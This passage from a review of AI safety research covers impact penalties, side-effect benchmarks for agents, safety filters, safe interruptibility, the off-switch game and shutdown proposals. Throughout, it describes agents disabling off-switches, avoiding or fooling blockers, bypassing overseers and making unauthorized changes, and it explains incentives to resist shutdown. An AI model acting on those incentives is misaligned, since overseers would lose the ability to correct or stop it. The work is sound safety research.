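The remedy is to simulate both branches forward, with the agent doing nothing further in either, and compare the futures. This requires a model of the world. Turner and colleagues tested the combinations in five small grid worlds. In each, the agent earned 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 points if it caused a particular side effect, though it could not see this deduction.

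| Agent | Wedges a crate in a corner | Bumps into a person | Disables its off-switch | Puts a rescued vase back | Blocks a passing pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, starting state | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, inaction | No | No | No | Yes | No |
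| Attainable utility, stepwise, no simulation | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, losses only | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, with simulation | No | No | No | No | No |

The agent with no penalty did well in the worlds in the last two columns, which test whether a penalty creates new bad behaviour, as do the sushi and vase tests. Only one of Krakovna and colleagues' three main tests checks whether a penalty prevents damage the agent would otherwise do. In that test, an agent that takes the shortest path pushes a box into a corner where nobody can retrieve it. Relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to take the longer, safer path, but the simple measure of returning to the baseline did not.

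These results are close to a best case because the worlds were tiny, most of the penalized agents had a perfect model of them, and Krakovna and colleagues chose the best of eight penalty weights separately for each test.

### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a much harder test on Conway's Game of Life, a grid where each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, and where a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. Green patterns do not affect its score, but they are fragile and often in its way. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing new cells at random.

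The software scores side effects by running each level for another 1,000 steps after the agent has finished, and also running a copy in which the agent never acted. It then compares the average density of green cells in the two runs, using a distance that grows with how far cells would have to move to make one match the other. Wainwright and Eckersley rule out training on this score because an agent that knew green cells mattered would only be avoiding a listed harm.

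When agents trained on the task reward alone, their side effects fell by 30–50% early on as they learned to focus on the task. After that, they became more skilled but no safer. The researchers then tried a simple impact penalty, subtracting λ from the reward for every cell that differed from its starting state. On levels without spawners, a λ of 1 gave the best balance, though safety was still poor. With larger penalties, the agents drifted towards inaction and never completed their goals, which is the inaction trap again. On levels with spawners, new cells increased the penalty whatever the agents did, so the agents had a reason to destroy the spawners, which is another form of interference. On levels where the agents only had to find the exit, even mild penalties almost completely stopped them from finding it, without making them any safer.

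Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tried attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a small network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. That number, which has no intended meaning, became the only auxiliary reward. After a million steps of learning how much of this reward the agent could attain, training on the real task began, with λ rising slowly to 0.1. The slow rise matters because an agent that faces a large penalty before it has adapted may avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

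The results varied by task. On an easy building task, the agent caused 28% of the side effects of an agent with no penalty, but in a later set of runs with the same settings it caused just over half. On a building task with spawners, it caused 39% of the side effects and earned 11% more reward. On a more crowded building task, it caused 63% of the side effects and earned less reward. On a removal task, side effects fell by about a quarter. An agent with the simple starting-state penalty protected green cells better on the last two tasks, where nothing changes unless the agent changes it, but it earned less reward, and on the task with spawners it usually earned none.

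Wainwright and Eckersley had expected that avoiding side effects must reduce task performance to some degree. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli reply that this may be true of the best possible policies but not of those that training finds, since their penalty improved performance on two of the four tasks. But the main comparison tested agents on the same levels they had trained on, eight at a time. Side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, although one version still reduced them considerably when every episode used a new level. Here too, the penalty could lead to inaction. Raising the final λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

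### Objections and replies

The best-known critique, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021), first questions the assumption that doing nothing is safe. The assumption holds for a cleaning robot, but a car whose driver does nothing on a highway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues had already noted that if the baseline is doing nothing, an agent driving on a winding road is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also spill in the resulting crash. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but admit that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task.

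Lindner and colleagues also argue that people sometimes want an agent to undo its own effects. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With the stepwise baseline and simulation, the agent receives a penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door behind it doesn't cancel that penalty. If the deviation measure counts gains as well as losses, closing the door adds a second penalty, because it changes what would otherwise have happened.

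The future-task approach, which Krakovna and others proposed in 2020, tries to resolve this by giving the agent extra reward for remaining able to carry out other tasks later in the same environment. It allows all offsetting and relies on the task reward to protect the useful result. For example, an agent that keeps earning points while the vase is safe won't put it back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues see three drawbacks. A reward large enough to protect the result may also make the agent overlook damage that comes with it. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps earning reward after the job is done has a reason to avoid shutdown.

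In chaotic environments, small disturbances grow, as they do in the weather, so almost any ordinary action leads to a future unlike the baseline. A penalty strong enough to prevent serious damage may therefore prevent the agent from acting at all. Better forecasting makes this worse because the agent can trace more of each action's consequences. Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities of outcomes rather than two particular futures, an idea from earlier work by Armstrong and Levinstein. SafeLife's scoring does something similar by averaging over 1,000 steps.

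The most important objection for preventing harm is that impact and harm are different quantities. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It would prefer a reaction that makes a little poison to one that makes a lot of oxygen. No value of λ, the weight on the penalty, fixes this, because λ scales both penalties equally.

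The same flaw appears in the disk-space task. Suppose the fast route deletes one large file that holds a colleague's research, while the careful route deletes fifty pieces of junk. If every combination of files is a possible state, the vase calculation gives a penalty of 0.5 for deleting the research and almost 1 for deleting the junk. Relative reachability would therefore push the agent towards deleting the research. With attainable utility preservation, designers could choose auxiliary rewards that reflect what people value. But they would then have to specify those values well across every state, which is the kind of task impact measures were meant to avoid.

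The penalty weight λ is also hard to choose. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues argue that the range of useful values can be narrow, so lowering λ by one step may cause a previously inactive agent to do damage.

More recently, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticized both attainable utility preservation and the future-task approach for protecting the agent's own options rather than those of the people it affects. If the disk-space agent moved everyone's files to a folder that only it could open, its options would barely change, because it could restore the files at any time, but the owners would have lost access to their work.

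### Later work

The experiments above are early work from 2018 to 2020, and none involves a language model. In November 2026, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarized research on side effects and cited only methods from 2017 to 2020. Newer methods mostly adapt parts of the earlier ones. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline but aims to penalize only negative effects, which it identifies from the agent's estimates of how good imagined situations would be. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation but adjusts the penalty's weight at run time. The medical method of Li and colleagues is related but counts only harm to patients, not change in general.

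### Side effects in language-model agents

Researchers have mostly measured the side effects of language-model agents rather than trained agents to avoid them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026) introduced SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorized. A program extracts every change the agent makes and flags those not on the list, apart from minor bookkeeping. The designers only need to list what the user has allowed, which is feasible when the task is small, and don't have to foresee every harm.

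Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. The 12.8% figure includes runs on 45 tasks where the request is ambiguous, for example because two emails fit the user's description, and the agent is supposed to ask before acting. These tasks have no goal to check, so the program counts the goal as met. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. Across all runs, the rate of unauthorized changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

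Like impact measures, SABench does not measure harm. It counts an unrequested comment on an internal ticket the same as a message to the wrong customer, although it separately reports which changes reached outsiders. The overall rate falls to 7.6% when only those changes are counted. On a subset of 115 tasks, instructions to confirm before acting cut unauthorized changes by 52–71% in three models but lowered their success rates by 13–17 percentage points.

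Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarm-Bench*, tested coding agents on tasks closer to the disk-space example. Starting from ordinary command-line tasks, one model made a small, innocent-looking change to the instructions and wrote a test for a specific harm. Another model then attempted the task. If it succeeded but also caused the harm, the task became a candidate for the benchmark. In one case, the user asks for a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding them twice. The agent meets that requirement by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to change.

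Four stronger models that had played no part in building the benchmark completed 95.1% of its 150 tasks. They succeeded but caused the harm being tested for in 58.2% of runs, and succeeded without causing it in 37.0%. Stronger models are therefore still prone to these harms, but Chen and colleagues kept only tasks that had already led a model to cause harm, so the figures don't measure how often agents do damage in everyday use. Human reviewers judged 84% of a sample of 25 tasks valid. Each task is checked for only one harm, so an agent that passes may have caused others.

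Both benchmarks evaluate agents but do not train them. The closest training methods use harms or effects that someone has specified, as does *RLVP* (2026), the July 2026 recipe for scoring an agent's steps. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) label each tool by whether it reads data, changes it or does something irreversible, such as sending an email. They then fine-tune small language models on examples that follow matching rules, including one to ask before any irreversible action. On new office tasks, violations by their main model fell from 0.15 per task to almost none. In an online shop with unfamiliar tools, however, two versions of the fine-tuned model made payments, cancellations or refunds without asking. They did so 24 and 37 times in 547 tasks, compared with 7 times for the original model.

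None of these projects trains a language-model agent on an impact measure such as relative reachability or attainable utility. One obstacle is computation. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is impractical beyond small grid worlds. A disk with just 50 files that an agent might delete has 2⁵⁰ states, more than a million billion. Attainable utility preservation avoids that comparison, but the agent must first learn how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal. In SafeLife, this took a million steps for a single goal.

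## Blocking harmful actions as they are attempted

Unlike a penalty, which prevents harm only if the agent learns from it, a safety filter can prevent harm even if the agent has learned nothing. It predicts the outcome of each action the agent proposes before the action takes effect. If the predicted outcome is acceptable, the filter passes the action on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes another action.

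In the disk-space example, when the agent proposes the fast route, the filter checks who owns the files. Because some belong to other people, it blocks that route and runs either the careful one or nothing. A working filter rules out the fast route however valuable it is, whereas under a sanction the agent can still take it and accept the penalty.

### How a filter judges an action

An action can be unsafe before anything goes wrong, as when a car is driven too fast to stop at the next bend, so a filter that blocks unsafe actions has to look ahead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes one such filter, called a shield. For each action in each state, software computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks the action if this probability exceeds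 a chosen threshold. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, while a post-shield replaces an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. If every action exceeds the threshold, the pre-shield allows only the least risky one.

The calculation requires a model of the world, so its results are only as good as that model. The calculation also grows quickly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) describes a shield for the game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. The researchers reduced the game from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹² by ignoring everything irrelevant to safety, and looked only ten steps ahead. On a small board with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. On a larger board with three ghosts, it rose only from 1% to 7%, because the ghosts could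 surround the player in ways that a ten-step forecast did not reveal in time.

### A person as the filter

People can recognize many harms that they could not model, so a person can act as the filter. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch agents learn three Atari games for about four and a half hours. The person blocked every move that would cause a "catastrophe", such as steering the paddle in Pong too close to the bottom of the screen, and the agent received a penalty for each attempt. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and permanently replace them.

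In Pong and Space Invaders, agents with oversight played well and caused no catastrophes, while agents without it caused more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, oversight cut the death rate by a factor of 50 but not to zero. A player who dies at the right moment in this game repeats part of the first level and can collect more points there than on the second. After 16 million frames with an earlier Blocker, the agent began to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. This position probably looked too different from its training examples for the Blocker to intervene. The agent found this behaviour by random exploration, not by trying to fool the Blocker, and training reinforced it because it earned more points.

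The researchers also compared blocking with penalties alone. In Pong and Road Runner, they set the penalty higher than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so no reward could outweigh it. Catastrophes became rare but never stopped. In Pong, the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses something it learned earlier as it keeps learning. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone no longer experiences the penalty, and further training can weaken the avoidance until the agent tries the zone again. The agent under the Blocker had the same weakness. Even after mastering the game, it attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 episodes, but the Blocker stopped it each time.

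Human oversight takes a lot of time, and training a filter this way takes longer the safer the agent already is. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time by multiplying three numbers. In Pong, the person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, the agent attempted one catastrophe per 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts, which comes to about 4.4 hours. An agent that had already learned to avoid catastrophes would attempt one only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same number of examples would take about 110 days.

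### What an agent learns from being overridden

When a filter replaces an action, the training software has to record an action and a reward. Suppose the agent proposes the fast route and the filter substitutes the careful one, which earns a reward of 7.

| What the software records | What the agent learns |
|---|---|
| Fast route, −5 (a penalty) | To propose the careful route |
| Careful route, 7 | Nothing about the fast route |
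| Fast route, 7 | That proposing the fast route works as well as proposing the careful one |

Current methods for training robots with human help differ in the same way. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), RLIF turns the start of a human takeover into a negative reward, which teaches the robot to avoid whatever led to it, while HIL-SERL stores the person's corrective actions as examples to learn from. Such examples show the agent what to do instead, but they don't lower the value it assigns to what it was about to do. If the disk-space agent already values the fast route at 10 from earlier training, a record of the careful route earning 7 doesn't change that value. An agent behind a pre-shield also learns nothing about unsafe actions, because it never gets to try them.

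If the software records the fast route as earning 7, the agent can learn to rely on the filter to substitute the careful route. Proposing the fast route might earn 8 if the filter checks who owns the files faster than the agent could, and training would then favour proposing it every time. If the filter instead blocks the fast route and runs nothing in its place, the software records the fast route as earning 0, and the agent learns to avoid it without any added penalty.

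### Safe interruptibility

An agent that learns from interventions may learn to avoid the intervention rather than the harm. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. In a worse case, an agent could learn to disable the button that interrupts it.

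An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during training do not change what it eventually learns, so that in the long run it acts as if nobody will interrupt it again. Consider an agent that can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, or alternate between two states and earn 1 per step. In the second state, an overseer may force it to make a move that earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, alternating is worth 2 without interruptions, and staying put is worth 1.8. If the overseer interrupts at least half the time, alternating is worth at most 1.75. An agent that includes interruptions in its estimates therefore stays put and never enters the state where the overseer can interrupt it, so it is not safely interruptible.

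Whether an agent includes them depends on its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both estimate the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target built from the reward r and the discount factor γ:

- Q-learning: r + γ · (the value of the best action in the next state)
- Sarsa: r + γ · (the value of the action the agent actually takes next)

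Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about the best policy while the agent follows another one. Sarsa is on-policy and learns about the policy the agent is following. If the overseer forces the next action, Sarsa uses the value of that action to update its estimate for the step before, so a forced action with a low value lowers the estimate. Q-learning uses the value of the action it currently rates best, whichever action the overseer forces. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa by computing its update target with a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when the overseer has forced a different one.

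The proof requires the probability of an interruption to stay below 1 during learning, though it may approach 1, because an agent that is stopped every time may never explore enough to learn the best policy. The overseer therefore could not block every harmful action, and in the disk-space example some deletions would have to go through. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have already written a correct reward function. Safe interruptibility removes a reason to resist the overseer, but it does not make the agent learn to avoid harm. With only the task rewards of 10 and 7, a safely interruptible agent would learn to prefer the fast route and keep proposing it, however often someone stopped it.

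*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that knowing whether a method is on-policy or off-policy is not enough to tell whether its agents will ignore overrides. The repaired Sarsa is on-policy, yet it ignores them just as off-policy Q-learning does. Evolution strategies compare whole policies by the total reward each earns, so they take overrides fully into account and can favour policies that hide from oversight, disable an off switch or choose actions that don't trigger the block. The group comparison described earlier for language-model agents also scores whole attempts, so it probably gives agents similar incentives.

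### Optimal learning under a perfect filter

A filter can also keep an agent safe without a safety term in its reward and without lowering the best performance a safe agent could reach. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved this for the case where the software records the proposed action with the reward of its replacement, as in the last row of the table above. They define a set of failure states that the agent must never enter. A state is safe if some policy can avoid failure from there forever, and an action is safe if it is certain to lead to another safe state. Apart from technical conditions, the theorem has these premises:

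- Every training run starts in a safe state.
- The environment and the rewards follow fixed rules, and the rewards are bounded.
- The filter always outputs a safe action.
- The filter passes on every safe action unchanged, so it is no stricter than necessary.
- The same filter stays in place during training and deployment.

The agent starts in a safe state, and every action that reaches the environment leads to another safe state, so the agent never fails, even while its policy is still random. Learning works as usual because the environment and filter together form another environment with fixed rules. An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this kind also converges here.

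The proof that performance doesn't suffer compares two sets of actions. Everything the filter outputs is safe, and the agent can bring about any safe action by proposing it. The actions the agent can bring about are therefore exactly the safe ones. If φ(s, a) is the filter's output when the agent proposes a in state s, and V is the value of the next state, then

max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γV] = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γV].

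The left side is the agent's best value when it chooses freely under the filter, and the right side is its best value when it chooses only safe actions. Both values satisfy the same equation, which has only one solution, so they are equal. In the disk-space example, the safe options are the careful route, which earns 7, and doing nothing, which earns 0, so the best value is 7 with or without a harm term.

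### Testing the premises

On a shared computer, the first two premises can easily fail. Another program may already be deleting files when the agent starts, so no action is certain to prevent the loss. People also add files and change permissions, so a filter built for last month's rules may be wrong today. According to Oh and colleagues, one filter can serve any number of agents, but only while the environment and the set of failures stay the same.

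The premises about the filter are harder to meet. A filter that blocked every deletion would be safe, but the agent could earn only 0. A filter that failed to protect some of other people's files would let the agent earn 10, and training would steer the agent towards the actions it failed to block, as it did in Road Runner. The theorem covers neither case and gives no estimate of the loss when a filter is almost perfect.

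Exact methods for computing a perfect filter do not scale beyond about six continuous variables, according to Oh and colleagues, whose simulated car had at least 40. They therefore trained neural networks to approximate one. Their first filter used a network's estimate of whether an action was safe. It allowed some violations, though fewer than two standard methods without a filter. The second filter simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop the car. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and the agents earned at least as much as those trained without a filter. This test was reliable because a stationary car is known to be safe. A disk-space agent can also stop, but its filter would still need information about which files matter to whom.

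The filter's permanence matters because the guarantee applies to the policy and filter together. If the filter replaces the fast route with the careful one, a policy that always proposes the fast route still earns 7 and counts as optimal. That policy would destroy files as soon as someone removed the filter.

Adding a filter only after training can also hurt performance. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Turning Safety into Competence*, using simulated four-legged robots that race to reach each other's end of a field. They extended the theorem to games in which both players commit to safe play. Robots trained with a learned filter won 76.5% of their games. The researchers then added the same filter to robots trained with penalties, limits on violations or early termination. The share of games without a violation rose by up to 22.4 percentage points, but win rates changed by at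 most 7.4 points and stayed far below 76.5%. These robots kept proposing unsafe actions, and the constant corrections disrupted their play. In a version with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter cut the win rate of the strongest of these methods from 68.1% to 46.0%.

### FAITH and learned filters

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, learn the filter and the task policy together, without a model of the robot's dynamics. One network estimates the worst harm that will follow an action if the robot then acts as safely as it can. A second network, the filter, adjusts the proposed action. Its training minimizes

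(size of the adjustment)² + λ · (predicted harm above the limit),

where λ is a harm weight that rises during training. The task policy trains only on the task reward, with the filter in place. Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem of Oh and colleagues to this set-up but state that it gives no guarantee for the robot they deploy, because the learned filter only approximates a perfect one.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to walk without entering an area standing for a person. With the filter, the robot stayed out in 99.95% of 4,096 trials (all but two), compared with 80.37% without it, and kept 97% of the unfiltered robot's reward. In a harder test, the researchers pushed the robot at the start of each trial, sometimes so hard that it may have had no safe action left. The theorem does not apply there, but the filter is still designed to minimize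 the predicted harm. The robot learned to fall away from the person when it could not keep its balance. It stayed out in 85.45% of trials, compared with 21.53% without a filter and 84.52% with the best filter based on a simplified model of the robot, but earned about a third less reward than the unfiltered robot. The harm measure counts only how far the robot enters the protected area, not how hard it would hit someone.

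FAITH removes the harm weight from the agent's objective but still needs a harm weight to train the filter. In a simple test, the highest rewards lay outside the safe zone. Among runs that could have stayed safe, 100% did so with the maximum weight at its normal value, 99.99% at half that value, and 0.01% at a quarter.

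## Shutting an agent down for causing harm

Unlike a filter, a shutdown ends the agent's whole run, and it can reduce harm in two ways. As a correction, it stops harm already in progress, as in Matt Shumer's case, even if the agent knows nothing about off switches. As a punishment, it deters an agent that expects to be shut down for causing harm and would lose something if that happened.

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 retained. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was usually the technical means for physical harms and agentic systems, and the legal authority for informational, economic and societal harms. Stopping an agent in one place may also leave it running in another. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion without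 knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. Even a simple, well-marked switch can go unused. In February 2026, according to Perez, riders near Boston walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped it.

### Why deterrence and resistance share a source

Suppose the disk-space agent expects to earn 50 on later tasks if it keeps running. If destroying other people's files brings a 10% chance of shutdown, the fast route carries an expected loss of 5. That lowers its value from 10 to 5, below the careful route's 7, so the threat of shutdown deters the agent from destroying the files.

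Suppose the agent can also disable the off switch by giving up some value. If it is going to take the fast route anyway, it would give up as much as 5 to disable the switch, the same expected loss that deterred it. If it can still take the careful route, it would give up as much as 3. If it has to give up 2, for example, the fast route with the switch disabled is worth 8, and the agent takes it.

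The threat's deterrent effect and the agent's reason to disable the switch both come from the value of 50 that the agent places on continuing to run. If that value were zero, neither would exist, and if it were 500, both would be ten times as strong. Overseers can also shut down a careful agent by mistake. At a value of 50, a 2% risk of this loses the agent 1 on average, so it would give up as much as 1 to prevent it, although it harms nobody.

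*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* models both effects together. In its model, a large enough gain outweighs a finite penalty, as it does with a harm term. If a violation instead ends the run with no return, no gain is large enough to justify it. But once the agent can switch off its overseer, it prefers to do so when faced with an urgent request if the reward for complying is below a certain threshold. So even a threat that deters perfectly depends on the agent being unable to remove whoever makes it.

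### The off-switch game

An agent might also accept shutdown because it can learn from the overseer's decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

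Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −15 with probability 0.2. The overseer can tell which value the plan has, but makes the wrong decision with probability e.

| Robot's choice | If the plan is good (0.8) | If the plan is bad (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −15 | 5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to an overseer who never errs | 10 | 0 | 8 |
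| Defer to an overseer who errs at rate e | 10(1 − e) | −15e | 8 − 11e |

With a perfect overseer, deferring yields 3 more than acting, which is the expected harm the overseer prevents (0.2 × 15). Each error either blocks a good plan or lets a bad one through, so this gain shrinks as e rises. Deferring beats acting only if 8 − 11e is more than 5, so e must be below 3/11, or about 27%.

Shutdown isn't a punishment in the off-switch game, because the robot places no value on running for its own sake. It accepts being switched off because a sensible human would do that only if the plan were bad. If the switch-off came at random, it would carry no information about the plan, and waiting for the human would never beat the better of the robot's other two options, acting immediately or switching itself off.

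Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and strictly gains if it thinks its plan could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of its plan's value gains nothing by deferring and loses if the human might err. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

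### Objections to its premises

The robot becomes less willing to defer as it learns. If it comes to believe that the plan is good with probability 0.98, acting is worth 9.5 and deferring is worth 9.8 − 10.1e, so it defers only if the overseer's error rate e is below about 3%. This is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified, but an overconfident robot would bypass the overseer in the cases where it needs correcting.

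According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of the same information may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Asking the overseer may also reduce the payoff. If the overseer errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 6.9, so acting at once is better when each request lowers the payoff by more than 1.9.

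The human may also know less than the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when each side has private information, even a robot helping a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. For instance, an agent clearing disk space might know of a backup that its overseer can't see, and so expect the overseer to stop a harmless deletion. More communication never lowers the best total payoff, but Garber and colleagues find that limited communication can make the robot defer less often.

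The way designers collect people's preferences can also cause a problem. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider people forced to choose between two options they cannot compare. Such people may choose differently on different days, which makes them look error-prone even if they are rational. A robot that allows for no uncertainty about their preferences would then never defer to them. People who rate language-model answers usually face forced choices of this kind.

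The hardest premise to meet may be that the robot already aims at the human's good. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that giving an AI this aim is an unsolved problem, and proposes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts shutdown. A disk-space agent trained only on task reward does not meet the premise. Its objective leaves out the owners of the files, so their objections would give it no information about what it was trained to pursue.

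### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Utility indifference, an idea from Stuart Armstrong, removes an agent's preference between continuing to run and being shut down. When someone shuts the agent down, its objective gives it the utility it would have expected from continuing. If that is 50 units, the agent receives 50 when shut down, so it has no reason to resist.

An agent that is indifferent to shutdown has no reason to avoid it either. The 10% risk of shutdown no longer lowers the value of the fast route for the disk-space agent, so the route is worth 10 again and the agent takes it. Operators can still shut the agent down to correct it, but shutdown no longer works as a punishment. Safe interruptibility also leaves the agent without a reason to avoid harm.

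How well a compensating reward keeps an agent from resisting shutdown depends on how designers calculate it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version that gives the agent the reward it expects once it has reached a state where someone can press the shutdown button. Suppose it expects 20 there but 50 if it stays away. A compensating reward of 20 makes it indifferent to shutdown once it arrives, but it still gains 30 by never going there. An agent with this version may also build other programs that lack its shutdown behavior. The paper suggests giving the agent the reward it would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether, which is 50 in this example.

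Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that earlier work by Soares and colleagues found that designers could at best make an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such an agent has no reason to protect the switch, so even a small advantage in disabling it could lead the agent to do so.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes changing what the agent has preferences about. Under a rule called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent prefers some runs to others of the same length but has no preference between runs of different lengths. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference between options if it chooses among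 them at random.

Thornley has proved that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a rule for choosing under uncertainty. When two options allow the same set of possible run lengths, the agent adds up what it would earn at each length, ignoring how likely each length is, and prefers the option with the higher total. Suppose the agent earns 10 if someone shuts it down early and 60 otherwise, and can give up 1 in either case to cut the risk of early shutdown from 10% to 1%. Giving up 1 would lower its total from 70 to 68, so the agent leaves the risk at 10%.

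| | Not paying | Paying 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings if shut down early | 10 | 9 |
| Earnings if not | 60 | 59 |
| Average, weighted by probability | 55 | 58.5 |
| Sum used under Thornley's rule | 70 | 68 |

Unlike an ordinary agent, an agent following Thornley's rule won't give up reward to avoid being shut down. For the same reason, the threat of shutdown doesn't deter it from causing harm. If the fast route earns 3 more than the careful one whether the run is short or long, the agent takes the fast route, however much that raises the risk of shutdown.

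Cullen and colleagues train for POST by making repetition costly. The agent plays the same small grid 32 times without remembering earlier rounds. It can collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. Its reward is the share it collects of the coins available at the run length it chose, multiplied by

0.9^(a − (i − 1)/k),

where i is the round, k is the number of possible lengths and a is how often it has already chosen this one. With two lengths, an agent that chose the long run in rounds one and two receives 90% of the usual reward for choosing it again in round three, and 111% for switching to the short run. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, the best it can do is choose at random.

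On new grids, agents trained this way collected 74% of the coins available at their chosen length, compared with 67% and 64% for agents trained with the same two algorithms on an ordinary reward. On a scale from 0 for always choosing the same length to 1 for choosing two lengths equally often, agents trained this way scored 0.75 and 0.77, while the ordinary agents scored 0. Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model on text versions of the task. In 1,000 new cases, the model chose the best short run 564 times and the best long run 436 times.

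The test closest to real shutdown gave the language model 100 chances to weaken a human overseer's control. The ordinary version took 91% of them and the POST version took 47%. The drop is large, but under Thornley's rule the rate should be 0%, because the option that preserved oversight earned more at each run length. A rate near one half suggests that the model learned to pick run lengths at random but has not yet learned to apply the rule under uncertainty. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this.

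In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that POST reduces performance too much. If a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a longer run offers a coin worth 100, a POST agent chooses each run half the time and averages 51. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday one. They rely on Thornley's argument that such agents would still do useful work in uncertain settings, much as people would if they were certain they could not change their chance of dying.

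### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the opposite approach, in which the AI's primary goal is to be shut down and its ordinary task comes second. Its designers place the AI in an inner sandbox within an outer one, with an off switch between the two. They make the outer sandbox as strong as possible and the inner one deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability lets the AI reach the switch. For instance, designers worried about unrestricted web access can set up a public website that triggers shutdown as soon as the AI visits it. An AI too weak to reach the switch does best by working on its task.

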